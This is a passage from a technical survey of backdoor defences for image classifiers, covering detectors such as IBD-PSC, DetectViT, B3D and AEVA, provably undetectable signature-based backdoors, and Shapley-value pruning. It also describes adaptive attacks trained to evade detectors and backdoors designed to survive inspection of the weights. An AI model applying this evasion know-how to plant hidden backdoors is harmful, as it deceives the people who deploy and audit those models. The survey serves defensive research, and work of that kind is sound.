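On CIFAR-10, an ordinary prediction took 5 milliseconds, IBD-PSC took 17, SCALE-UP 21, STRIP 65 and TeCo 560. Hou and colleagues call IBD-PSC's extra time negligible, although it more than triples the time per image. They assumed that the five models with scaled-up parameters run at the same time on different machines. A defender with one machine has to load them all into memory at once or run them one after another. Storing them takes almost no extra space, because the defender can recreate them from the original model.

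### False alarms in the target class

AUROC doesn't show how many clean images a detector rejects at its actual threshold. Hou and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, separating clean images of the target class from those of the other nine classes:

| Attack | SCALE-UP, target class | SCALE-UP, other classes | IBD-PSC, target class | IBD-PSC, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.7% | 29.0% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
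| Blend | 54.3% | 19.8% | 18.3% | 2.6% |
| Physical | 90.6% | 24.0% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| WaNet | 76.7% | 28.1% | 69.2% | 8.2% |
| ISSBA | 93.9% | 20.7% | 17.2% | 0.6% |
| BATT | 57.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| SRA | 65.6% | 29.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Adap-Patch | 93.8% | 25.8% | 4.3% | 3.0% |

SCALE-UP flags 54–94% of clean images in the target class and 19–29% of those in other classes. If all ten classes are equally common, it flags about a third of all clean images under BadNets, even though its AUROC is 0.962. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but SCALE-UP can produce only a few different scores, which limits the choice of threshold.

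As with MSPC's false alarms, the high figures for the target class may arise because the model predicts the target label by default when an image has lost most of its detail.

IBD-PSC causes far fewer false alarms, but it has the same problem under WaNet, where it flags 69.2% of clean images in the target class. In a task with ten classes of equal size, it would flag about 14% of all clean images, including those in the other classes. This problem is not visible in the AUROC, which is 0.984. A traffic-sign system that had such a backdoor and used IBD-PSC would reject most genuine signs of one kind.

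Part of IBD-PSC's advantage comes from using probabilities. When Hou and colleagues built a variant that checks only whether the label stays the same, false alarms in the other classes rose from 1.9% to 9.8% under BadNets. This was still much lower than SCALE-UP's 29.0%, so changing the parameters helps even without probabilities.

A defender often doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. On five clean models per dataset, IBD-PSC flagged 2–3% of clean images on CIFAR-10, 6–7% on GTSRB and less than 0.4% on the ImageNet subset. TeCo had flagged about 55% of clean traffic signs in a similar test. Hou and colleagues attribute the higher rate on GTSRB to overfitting, as Guo and colleagues had for SCALE-UP.

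### Weak triggers and attackers who know the method

IBD-PSC also works when the attacker poisons few images. At a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-10, the BadNets and BATT attacks still succeeded more than 96% of the time, and IBD-PSC's AUROC was 0.955 for BadNets and 0.913 for BATT.

TeCo did better than IBD-PSC on WaNet at low poisoning rates. At 1%, where the attack succeeded only 28.6% of the time, both detectors caught every triggered image that received the target label, but IBD-PSC also flagged 12.9% of clean images, compared with 6.8% for TeCo. SCALE-UP's AUROC was 0.467.

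Hou and colleagues then designed attacks against their own method. In the first, the attacker trains the model to classify clean images correctly even after the enlargement, so that they too look consistent. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{bd}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{ada}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{bd}$ is the ordinary backdoor loss and $\mathcal{L}_{ada}$ is the loss of the enlarged model on clean images. The AUROC stayed at 0.979 or higher for BadNets and BATT. WaNet was harder to detect:

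| $\alpha$ | Clean accuracy | ASR | AUROC of IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90.6% | 94.8% | 0.947 |
| 0.5 | 89.1% | 97.7% | 0.956 |
| 0.9 | 87.7% | 93.5% | 0.931 |
| 0.99 | 87.9% | 81.3% | 0.819 |

AUROC is lowest at the most extreme setting, $\alpha=0.99$, which gives the evasive part of the loss only 1% of the weight. This is odd, because a model trained this way should be the closest to ordinary WaNet. ASR is also lowest at this setting, so much of the fall in AUROC may come from triggers that no longer work.

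The detector still works against a model trained to evade it because it selects layers after the attack. The preparation stage gave $k=10$ for an ordinary backdoored model and $k=15$ for the evasive one, reaching earlier layers that the attacker hadn't protected. An attacker who knows this rule could train the model against many values of $k$ at once, which would be a harder test than the one Hou and colleagues ran.

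The second attack lowers the enlarged model's confidence in the target label for triggered images to about 0.8, below the threshold of 0.9. With a small weight on this goal, the AUROC for BadNets fell to 0.877, but clean accuracy fell to 83.2%, compared with 94.4% for a model without a backdoor. With a larger weight, the BadNets model classified only 10.1% of clean images correctly, which is no better than guessing.

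Hou and colleagues also tried the equivalent of the attack that had defeated SCALE-UP. They trained the enlarged model to give triggered images their true labels, but the network failed to learn the backdoor. When they used some other wrong label, clean accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points.

Later attack papers report more success at evading IBD-PSC. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports additional experiments in which SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC detect three older attacks but miss the paper's new one. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports that predictions for triggered images stay stable under parameter enlargement only when the attack has a single target class.

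### Cleaning a training set

Like MSPC, IBD-PSC can also score the images of a suspect training set, using a model trained on that set. In Hou and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it caught all the poisoned images from BadNets, WaNet and BATT, but also flagged 6.6–8.1% of the clean ones. MSPC's weak result in the same comparison was on WaNet. Hou and colleagues suspect this is because they used the full version of the attack, whereas Pal and colleagues used the simpler one.

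Hou and colleagues started with a set of 50,000 images, about 5,000 of them poisoned, removed the 7,985 to 9,119 that were flagged, and retrained. The ASR was then 0.5% for BadNets, 0.2% for WaNet and 0.9% for BATT. The retrained models had a clean accuracy of 86.0–89.3%, compared with 92.9–94.8% for the backdoored models in the main tests. Unlike MSPC, this approach needs some clean images.

### Networks without batch normalisation

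Hou and colleagues tested IBD-PSC on two more architectures, PreActResNet18 and MobileNet, where its AUROC was at least 0.937. Both are convolutional networks with batch normalisation. Vision transformers usually use layer normalisation instead, which also has learned parameters that a defender could multiply. But layer normalisation recalculates the mean and standard deviation for every input, so later layers may partly cancel the scaling. There appears to be no published version of IBD-PSC for vision transformers.

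*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use several attention heads in each layer to weight the patches by importance. On clean images, the heads attend to different places and are about equally focused. A visible patch trigger makes nearly all of them attend to the same spot, while a faint trigger pattern over the whole image makes some heads much more focused than others.

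DetectViT computes one score for each effect and flags an image if either score is more than three standard deviations above its mean on a calibration set of 64 to 128 presumably clean images. These images can come from an unrelated dataset. Against BadCLIP, an attack on a model that links images and text, DetectViT caught every triggered image and flagged 0.17% of clean ones. In the same test, SCALE-UP caught 91.8% of triggered images and flagged 65.0% of clean ones, while TeCo caught 99.2% and flagged 39.5%.

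DetectViT needs no altered copies of the image or the model, because it uses attention weights that the network computes anyway. It does need access to those weights, so like IBD-PSC, it doesn't help a customer who has only query access. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) describes a detector closer to parameter scaling, for models that generate pictures from text. It scales the connections between the prompt and the picture, and flags a prompt when the effect of this scaling differs too much from the effect seen with ordinary prompts.

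## Testing a whole model through queries (B3D and AEVA)

STRIP, TeCo and SCALE-UP can act only when a triggered image arrives. A hospital choosing a prediction service, or a carmaker about to install a traffic-sign classifier, would want to know beforehand whether the model has a backdoor. B3D and AEVA test for one using only queries. B3D needs the model's probabilities, while AEVA needs only its labels.

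B3D and AEVA build on Neural Cleanse, which flags a model if the patch needed to make it predict one label is far smaller than the patches needed for the others. Neural Cleanse finds these patches with the model's gradients, so it needs white-box access. B3D and AEVA instead estimate the gradients from the model's outputs.

### B3D: searching for the smallest trigger

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, search for a trigger for each class $c$ in turn. They look for the mask $m$ and pattern $t$ that minimise

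$$F(m,t)=\sum_{x\in X}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot t),\,c\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1\Big]$$

where $X$ is a set of clean images. The first term is small when the patch makes the model assign the images to class $c$. The second term counts the pixels in the mask, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small patches.

A defender without gradients can't calculate which pixels to add to the mask. B3D therefore gives each pixel a probability $q$ of being in the mask and improves these probabilities step by step:

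1. Draw 50 random masks according to the current probabilities.
2. Apply each mask with the current pattern to a batch of clean images, send them to the model, and compute $F$ from its answers.
3. Estimate the slope of the loss for each pixel as the average of $F(m_j)\cdot 2(m_j-q)$ over the 50 masks.
4. Adjust the probabilities to lower the loss.
5. Improve the colours of the pattern in a similar way, with another 50 random samples.

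Suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.5, and the defender draws just two masks. The mask with the pixel has a loss of 1, and the one without it has a loss of 3. The estimated slope is (1 × 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 2 × 0.5) / 2 = −1. The negative slope means including the pixel lowers the loss, so B3D raises the pixel's probability.

Once the search has converged for every class, B3D compares the sizes of the triggers. If five classes need triggers of 30, 34, 36, 38 and 3 pixels, the median is 34 and the median distance from it, called the median absolute deviation, is 4. Neural Cleanse multiplies this deviation by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, then divides each trigger's distance from the median by the result to get an anomaly index. The smallest trigger's index is 31 / 5.93 = 5.2, well above the usual cut-off of 2. Dong and colleagues found this test unreliable for models with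 few classes, so they also flag any trigger smaller than a quarter of the median.

#### Detection rates

Dong and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, 172 on GTSRB and 200 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A quarter of the networks in each group had no backdoor. The others had BadNets triggers, which measured one to three pixels a side on the first two datasets and 15 pixels a side on the much larger ImageNet pictures. The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether a model had a backdoor:

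| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | B3D | B3D without clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| GTSRB | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |

B3D does as well as Neural Cleanse with less access to the model, partly because it raises fewer false alarms. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged 8 of the 50 clean models and B3D flagged 2. Neural Cleanse allows mask values between 0 and 1, so it sometimes finds a faint mask that counts as small even though it covers a large area and doesn't resemble a real trigger. B3D's mask values tend towards 0 or 1.

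These figures don't show whether B3D found the right target label. On GTSRB, it named the true target and no other class in only 71 of 129 backdoored models. With single-pixel triggers, it named extra classes in 33 of 43 models. Dong and colleagues examined one CIFAR-10 model with two flagged classes and concluded that both backdoors were real, because poisoning can affect classes that the attacker didn't choose. A buyer who only wants to accept or reject a model doesn't need to know exactly which classes are targets.

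Although the paper's title refers to limited data, the tests also gave B3D plenty of clean images: 10,000 for CIFAR-10, 12,630 for GTSRB and 500 for the ImageNet subset.

#### Working without clean images

B3D-SS, the variant for defenders with no clean data, makes its own images. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, it starts with random noise and adjusts each image through queries until the model assigns it to a chosen class. It makes 100 images per class and then runs the same trigger search on them.

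The pictures must be spread across all the classes. If the model already assigned most of them to "ship", a tiny trigger would be enough to move the rest there, and B3D-SS would flag "ship" even if the model were clean.

Random noise didn't work for ImageNet, where the pictures have far more pixels, so Dong and colleagues instead used BigGAN, a network that generates realistic photographs. A defender with an unusual task, such as classifying machine faults, may not have a suitable generator.

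The variant was less precise on VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Its reported accuracy is 97.5%, but this counts as correct six backdoored models for which it flagged only wrong classes. It flagged only the true target class in 90 of the 150 backdoored models.

#### Using the trigger as a filter

A defender can also use the trigger that B3D finds to check incoming images. The defender pastes it onto each image and compares the model's probabilities before and after. The prediction for a clean image should change sharply, while an image that already contains a trigger should keep the target label. This takes two queries per image. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the AUROC was 0.996 on CIFAR-10 (compared with 0.933 for STRIP), 0.995 on GTSRB (0.494 for STRIP) and 0.981 on the ImageNet subset (0.713 for STRIP).

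Clean images of the target class may cause false alarms, because the model already gives them the label that the trigger would produce.

### AEVA: looking for a peak in the perturbation

Guo, Li and Liu (2021) designed AEVA, short for "adversarial extreme value analysis", for a buyer who has a few clean images of each class and can see only the model's predicted labels, not its probabilities.

A trigger search like B3D's is hard to run when the model returns only labels. Most candidate triggers don't change the label of most images, so the defender can't tell whether one candidate is closer to working than another. AEVA instead looks for a separate small perturbation $\mu$ for each image that makes the model predict the label under test when added to the pixels. Guo, Li and Liu justify this by writing a patched image as $x+\mu-m\odot x$, with $\mu=m\odot t$. The last term affects only the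 pixels under the patch, so for a small patch, finding the perturbation is close to finding the trigger.

AEVA predicts that the perturbation for the target label will concentrate where the trigger was. The paper proves this for a linear model as the number of poisoned training images grows without limit. The trigger pixels are always the same and always come with the target label, so the model puts nearly all its weight on them. A second proof covers a kernel regression like the one behind SCALE-UP's theorem. The experiments used real networks with about 10% of the training data poisoned, so the proofs explain the idea but don't guarantee that it works in that setting.

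To test a label, AEVA does the following for each clean image from the other classes:

1. Mix the image with a clean image that has the label under test, adjusting the proportions until the model is on the boundary between giving that label and giving another.
2. Add 200 different patterns of very faint noise and record whether the model returns the label under test.
3. Average the noise patterns, counting them as positive if they produced the label and negative if they didn't. The result estimates the gradient.
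4. Use such estimates to find a perturbation that is as small as possible, and record its largest value, the peak.

To score a label, AEVA takes the highest peak among the images of each source class and adds these peaks up. It then runs an outlier test like Neural Cleanse's and flags any label with an anomaly index above 4.

A single image isn't enough to reliably tell a target label from an ordinary one. Guo, Li and Liu computed 1,000 perturbations each for target labels and ordinary labels on CIFAR-10, and 47% of the peaks for target labels were no higher than the highest peak for an ordinary label. If the peaks are independent, the chance that six images all give such a low peak for a target label is 0.47⁶, or about 1%.

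#### Detection rates and limits

Guo, Li and Liu tested 240 backdoored and 240 clean models on each of three datasets, using ResNet and DenseNet networks. The faint patch in the table is a 4-by-4 square mixed into the image at 10% strength, and the invisible attack uses a trigger that is hard to see. AEVA had to flag the target label and no other for a backdoored model to count as detected:

| Dataset | BadNets | Faint patch | Label-consistent | Invisible | Clean models passed |
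|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.3% | 100% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 96.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

On BadNets, AEVA had a lower AUROC than Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 (0.930 against 0.976) but a higher one on Tiny ImageNet (0.988 against 0.956). This may be because the outlier test compares only ten scores on CIFAR-10 but 200 on Tiny ImageNet.

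AEVA used 40 clean images per class. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it needed about 32 per class for its best results, or about 6,400 in total. It still found most backdoors there with images from only eight classes.

An attacker can weaken the peak by spreading the trigger out. On Tiny ImageNet, AEVA stopped working for patches of 14 by 14 pixels or more. It also did worse when the attacker taught the model several triggers for the same label, detecting 81.7% of models with two triggers and 48.3% of those with three. Adding up the five largest values of each perturbation instead of using only the largest raised these rates to 93.3% and 88.3%. Backdoors for many different labels are also a problem because the target labels are then no longer outliers.

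Guo, Li and Liu argue that large, faint triggers make a model too fragile to be useful. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a trigger that covered the whole image at 10% strength. Very slight noise made the networks misclassify 67.8% of ordinary images, compared with 0.2% for a clean network. A buyer could check for this fragility with a few queries.

Neither team tested a warp such as WaNet. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, tried to cover more kinds of trigger. The defender picks a general type, such as a patch, a blended pattern, a colour filter or a warp. The search starts with a random trigger of this type and makes small random changes, keeping a change if more images move towards the target label. Early on, it sometimes keeps a worse trigger to avoid getting stuck. A modified objective covers all-to-all and source-specific attacks. Popovic and colleagues report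 almost perfect detection and better results than B3D and AEVA, but the defender has to include the right type of trigger in the search.

### What the queries cost

Neither Dong and colleagues nor Guo, Li and Liu give a total number of queries, but their settings allow a rough calculation. Each step of B3D uses 50 samples for the mask and 50 for the pattern, so it takes 100 queries per image in the batch. Assuming a batch of 32 images and 1,000 steps per class, testing a ten-class model would take 32 million queries.

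AEVA tests each of the ten labels on 40 images from each of the nine other classes, which requires 3,600 perturbations. Each gradient estimate takes 200 queries, so the test needs at least 720,000 queries. For the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, the same calculation gives about 318 million. The real totals are higher, because AEVA also has to find the boundary and may need several estimates per image.

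| Method | What it tests | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | One image | 6 |
| TeCo | One image | At most 76 |
| STRIP | One image | 10 to 100 |
| B3D, ten classes | The model, once | 32 million with the assumed values |
| AEVA, ten classes | The model, once | At least 720,000 |

With the minimum number of queries AEVA needs, a customer could check 120,000 images using SCALE-UP. Either model-level test would be impractical on a service that charges for each prediction or limits how many a customer can request. A service might also block the customer, since thousands of nearly identical images look like an attack on the model. The tests are better suited to a buyer who can run the model on their own machines but can't look inside it, for example because it came as a sealed program.

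### Backdoors that no efficient query test can find

B3D and AEVA work because ordinary backdoor training leaves a trigger that a search can approach gradually. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker who controls the finished model can plant a backdoor without leaving such a trigger. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

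Their construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The backdoored classifier gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two differ. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm can do this, even if it can query both models. "Efficient" here means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

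The theorem therefore applies to B3D, AEVA and any future test that relies on a feasible number of queries. It doesn't make every backdoor undetectable, because it assumes an attacker who can alter the model itself, which someone who only adds poisoned pictures to a training set can't do. B3D and AEVA remain useful against the simpler backdoors they were tested on.

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors and proved that they stay hidden from a defender who can read all the weights and the training data. The proofs cover two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, but not the convolutional networks used in the tests above. They rely on further assumptions that computers can't solve certain problems efficiently.

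#### If the defender already has a triggered input

The theorem about finding a triggered input doesn't apply to a defender who has already recorded one. But the signature construction also has a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. Even someone who can ask for triggered versions of inputs of their choice can't produce a new one without the key. The defender therefore has no trigger to paste onto other images, so B3D's filter wouldn't work.

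The theorem leaves open whether the defender could recognise the recorded input as triggered. The rest of this paragraph is inference, not a result from the paper. Changing the input should usually make the signature invalid, and the model would then return its normal answer. SCALE-UP and STRIP flag inputs whose predictions are unusually stable, so they would probably miss this input. A test for unusually fragile predictions might catch it, but would also flag ordinary inputs near a decision boundary.

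Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a way to disable a backdoor without detecting it, in which the defender adds random noise to the input before classifying it. This works if the defender knows how much the attacker can change an input and the attacker doesn't know what noise to expect. An attacker who knows the noise can design the backdoor to survive it. The signature backdoor can also persist through a few rounds of further training, so that isn't a reliable defence either.

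#### A working implementation

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, used only standard numerical software to build one of the backdoors meant to withstand inspection of the weights. The secret key, a fixed change to the input, reversed 86.9% of the model's predictions, and at least 99.8% after they adjusted the settings. A random change of the same kind reversed about half, as expected by chance. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate on unmodified inputs, compared with 68.4% for a model without the backdoor, so both were weak classifiers for a two-class task.

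Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests, and none distinguished the backdoored model from the clean one. They also compared two clean models and again found no difference. This control shows that the tests don't raise false alarms, but not whether they would detect a real backdoor. A comparison with an easily detectable backdoor would have been more informative.

The tests used fixed sets of inputs, so they don't show how the model would perform against a defender who chooses each query based on earlier answers, as B3D and AEVA do. Collins and colleagues also didn't test the mathematical assumption behind the proof. Their inputs had at most 128 values, and they warn that the underlying problem may not be hard at this size.

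The backdoor may be exposed when it is used, because the attacker applies the same change every time and a defender who logs inputs might notice it recurring. It also seems that a defender with one triggered input and its original could subtract the original to recover the secret change, then test it on other inputs. The signature construction rules out this kind of copying, but it isn't guaranteed to stay hidden from someone who can read the weights.

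## Repairing a model with one image per class (Shapley Pruning)

Shapley Pruning scores a network's neurons to find the ones that make the trigger work, then removes them to eliminate the backdoor, so it needs white-box access. In *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021), Guan, Tu and colleagues tested it with one image per class and with no images. They presented the paper in 2022 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference.

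The repair has five steps:

1. For each class, reconstruct the smallest patch that makes the model assign the clean images to that class.
2. Compare the sizes of the patches. If one is far smaller than the rest, treat its class as the target label.
3. Paste this patch onto the clean images and estimate how much each neuron contributes to the ASR.
4. Remove the neurons that contribute most, about 1% of the total.
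5. Fine-tune the remaining network on the clean images.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Shapley Pruning searches for a patch in the same way as Neural Cleanse, and it minimises nearly the same sum as B3D. B3D has to use many queries to estimate how each pixel should change, whereas a defender with the weights can calculate this exactly for all pixels at once.

Neural Cleanse finds the target label by comparing mask sizes using the median absolute deviation. Guan and colleagues found that the search sometimes fails to shrink the mask for an ordinary class, and that these oversized masks cause false alarms. They therefore calculate the deviation only from masks smaller than the median.

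Suppose nine classes need masks of size 20, 70, 74, 78, 80, 120, 150, 300 and 400. The median is 80, and the two versions of the test give these results:

| Masks used | Median distance from 80 | Multiplied by 1.4826 | Index of the smallest mask | Index of the largest mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 40 | 59.3 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| The four below the median | 8 | 11.9 | 5.1 | Not tested |

With a cut-off of 2, a two-sided outlier test on all nine masks would flag the class with the largest mask and miss the real target. The modified test flags only the class with the smallest mask. Guan and colleagues derive the cut-off from a confidence level the defender chooses. A level of 95% gives 1.96.

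### What a neuron contributes to the attack

With a reconstructed trigger, the defender can measure the ASR of any version of the network, including one with some neurons switched off. In a convolutional network, "neuron" here means a whole filter, which produces one channel of a layer's output.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are neurons and the payoff is the ASR. Imagine that the neurons join the network one at a time. A neuron's marginal contribution is the change in ASR when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders of joining:

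$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{c!\,(n-c-1)!}{n!}\,\big(m(C\cup\{i\})-m(C)\big)$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ neurons, $C$ is a group of $c$ neurons that doesn't include neuron $i$, and $m(C)$ is the ASR when only the neurons in $C$ are active. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the neurons in $C$ join before $i$.

Take a network with three neurons. The ASR is 0.6 with neuron a alone, 1.0 with a and b, and 0 whenever a is missing. Neuron c changes nothing. There are six possible orders:

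| Order of joining | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The three values add up to 1.0, the ASR of the full network. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) developed the approach for large networks in *Neuron Shapley*. They point out that this is the only way of dividing the total that has three properties: a neuron that never changes the result gets zero, interchangeable neurons get equal shares, and a neuron's share for the sum of two measures is the sum of its shares for each.

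A simpler test would switch off one neuron at a time. In this example, the ASR falls by 1.0 without neuron a and by 0.4 without neuron b, so the drops add up to 1.4, more than the original ASR of 1.0. The simpler test can also miss a backdoor. If either of two neurons is enough to make the trigger work, switching off one changes nothing, so both look harmless even though each would have a Shapley value of 0.5.

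*Fine-Pruning* (2018) instead removes the neurons that are least active on clean images first, until clean accuracy falls too far. Suppose the average activation is 0 for c, 0.1 for b and 0.7 for a, and that a also helps the model recognise ordinary objects. Fine-Pruning would remove c, which has no effect, and then b, which leaves the ASR at 0.6. It might stop there because removing a would harm clean accuracy. A ranking by Shapley value puts a first, and removing a brings the ASR to 0.

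Activations are also less reliable when clean images are scarce. Guan and colleagues note that ten images may not activate all the healthy neurons, so some look dormant and Fine-Pruning removes them.

Ghorbani and Zou's experiments support the idea that a few neurons can matter far more than the rest. In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, switching off the ten filters with the highest Shapley values for accuracy lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%. Switching off the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while switching off 20 random filters had no effect.

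### Two shortcuts for estimating the values

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, count 4,810 neurons in a ResNet-18, which is too many to try every removal order. The defender therefore samples random orders. For each order, the defender starts with the full network, removes the neurons one by one, and records how much the ASR drops each time. The defender then averages each neuron's drops across the orders. Guan and colleagues found that 50 orders were enough when they added two shortcuts.

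To save time, the defender abandons an order once the ASR falls below a discarding threshold such as 0.2. The ASR usually collapses after the defender removes a small share of the neurons, and later removals can't lower it much further. Ghorbani and Zou use a similar cut-off but count the remaining neurons as contributing zero, whereas Guan and colleagues record nothing for them. With only 50 orders, counting zeros would lower the ranking of an important neuron that happened to come late in many of them.

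Discarding these measurements introduces a bias. In the three-neuron game, the defender measures b only in orders where b is removed before a. Removing b then always causes a drop of 0.4, so its estimate is 0.4 instead of 0.2. The estimates for a and c are still 0.8 and 0, so the ranking doesn't change. Counting the later neurons as zero would give the correct values here, but would need more orders to produce a stable ranking in a large network.

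The other shortcut is an $\epsilon$-greedy rule, which favours promising neurons but still samples the others. The first 30 orders are random. The defender then separates the neurons with the highest estimates so far from the rest. To build each new order, the defender repeatedly picks a neuron from the high-estimate group with probability $1-\epsilon$ and from the rest with probability $\epsilon$. Guan and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.5 for the next ten orders and 0.3 after that. The defender therefore tends to remove promising neurons early and measures them before the ASR collapses.

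This rule also moves the result away from the true Shapley value, which weights every order equally. It favours neurons that matter while most of the network is intact, as it will be for a defender who removes only about 1% of the neurons.

To check the estimates, Guan and colleagues calculated reference values from 5,000 orders. Of the 50 neurons that their method ranked highest after 50 orders, 46 were in the reference top 70, compared with only 27 for Ghorbani and Zou's estimator. That estimator keeps upper and lower bounds on each neuron's value and stops measuring a neuron once it clearly belongs inside or outside the top group. Guan and colleagues argue that these bounds are too cautious and take too long to rule neurons out.

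The check covers only one task, and 50 orders is a tight limit for Ghorbani and Zou's estimator. In their test on a smaller network, it needed up to about 10,000 samples for most filters, compared with about 100,000 for plain random sampling. The check therefore shows that the $\epsilon$-greedy rule gives a better ranking in a short time, but not that it would do so with a larger budget. Bandit estimators like Ghorbani and Zou's are still used. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) applies one to networks that learn several tasks in turn. Guan and colleagues later reused Shapley estimation with early stopping in TTBD, a method for repairing models already in use.

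Having one image per class also limits how finely the defender can measure the ASR. On CIFAR-10, nine of the ten images lie outside the target class. Without extra copies, the ASR can only change in steps of 11 percentage points, so many small contributions will look like zero in any one order.

### Results with one image per class

Guan and colleagues tested the repair on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces (YouTubeFace). Most of the models were versions of VGG11, a small convolutional network. The BadNets trigger was a coloured square covering about 1% of the image, with a poisoning rate of 1%. The "glasses" attack uses a pair of glasses as its trigger, as in Chen and colleagues' work. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent:

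| Attack and dataset | Before repair | Fine-Pruning | Neural Cleanse | Shapley Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, MNIST | 99.0, 100 | 97.0, 3.0 | 98.6, 29.9 | 99.0, 0.3 |
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 86.05, 99.57 | 35.4, 10.2 | 79.0, 46.3 | 85.63, 0.06 |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 97.0, 99.6 | 96.3, 6.2 | 96.7, 4.8 | 96.9, 0.5 |
| BadNets, YouTubeFace | 98.9, 99.8 | 97.5, 0.6 | 95.7, 7.4 | 98.6, 0.4 |
| Input-aware, MNIST | 99.4, 99.4 | 98.1, 2.7 | 99.3, 43.6 | 99.3, 0.2 |
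| Trojan, GTSRB | 97.1, 92.1 | 16.3, 2.6 | 95.0, 2.0 | 96.0, 1.0 |
| Glasses, YouTubeFace | 98.4, 100 | 90.7, 0.1 | 98.5, 64.3 | 95.9, 0.6 |
| WaNet, GTSRB | 98.2, 98.1 | 37.9, 10.8 | 97.9, 97.1 | 97.5, 0.9 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 95.2, 100 | 17.0, 0.8 | 90.4, 43.1 | 92.3, 0.5 |
| ResNet-34, YouTubeFace | 98.4, 100 | 97.9, 0.2 | 98.7, 0.3 | 98.5, 0.1 |

Shapley Pruning brings the ASR below 1% in all ten tests. Accuracy falls by less than one percentage point in seven of them, and by 2.9 points for ResNet-18 on traffic signs, 2.5 for the glasses attack and 1.1 for the Trojan attack. GangSweep, a variant of Neural Cleanse that searches for triggers with a generative network, did poorly with so little data and left the ASR on CIFAR-10 at 100%.

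The other methods do better when there are more classes, because one image per class then gives the defender more images. On CIFAR-10, the defender has only ten images, and Fine-Pruning, which removed up to a quarter of the neurons, couldn't recover the lost accuracy by retraining on them. All three methods in the table work well with ResNet-34 on faces, so that test provides little evidence of an advantage from Shapley values.

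Guan and colleagues tested Shapley Pruning on CIFAR-10 with 1, 50 and 300 images per class. The repair was best with 300 images, but only slightly better than with one.

On GTSRB, using one graphics card, Shapley Pruning took 671 seconds to reconstruct the triggers and 586 seconds to estimate the Shapley values. The total is about 21 minutes, compared with 12 minutes for Neural Cleanse. The trigger search handles each class separately, so it takes longer as the number of classes grows. At the same speed per class, the search alone would take about 52 minutes for a task with 200 classes.

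### How much depends on the reconstructed trigger

The reconstructed patches were in roughly the same place as the real triggers but differed in shape and colour. To measure the effect of this mismatch, Guan and colleagues repeated all ten repairs with the attacker's real trigger, which a defender wouldn't have. On average, the ASR fell from 0.45% to 0.29% and accuracy rose by 0.3 points. The largest difference was for the glasses, where the real trigger gave an accuracy of 97.3% instead of 95.9%.

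Neural Cleanse starts from the same kind of reconstructed patch but retrains the model to give patched images their correct labels. The model then learns to ignore that patch but may still respond to the real trigger, and with ten images it has little chance to learn anything more general. Shapley Pruning uses the patch only to rank neurons, so an inexact copy of the trigger is good enough if it activates the same neurons.

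This may explain the method's success against WaNet and the input-aware attack, whose triggers no single patch can reproduce. Guan and colleagues conclude that such attacks still rely on a small number of sensitive neurons. A patch that looks nothing like a warp might produce the target label through the same neurons. Against WaNet, retraining with Neural Cleanse left the ASR at 97.1%, while pruning reduced it to 0.9%.

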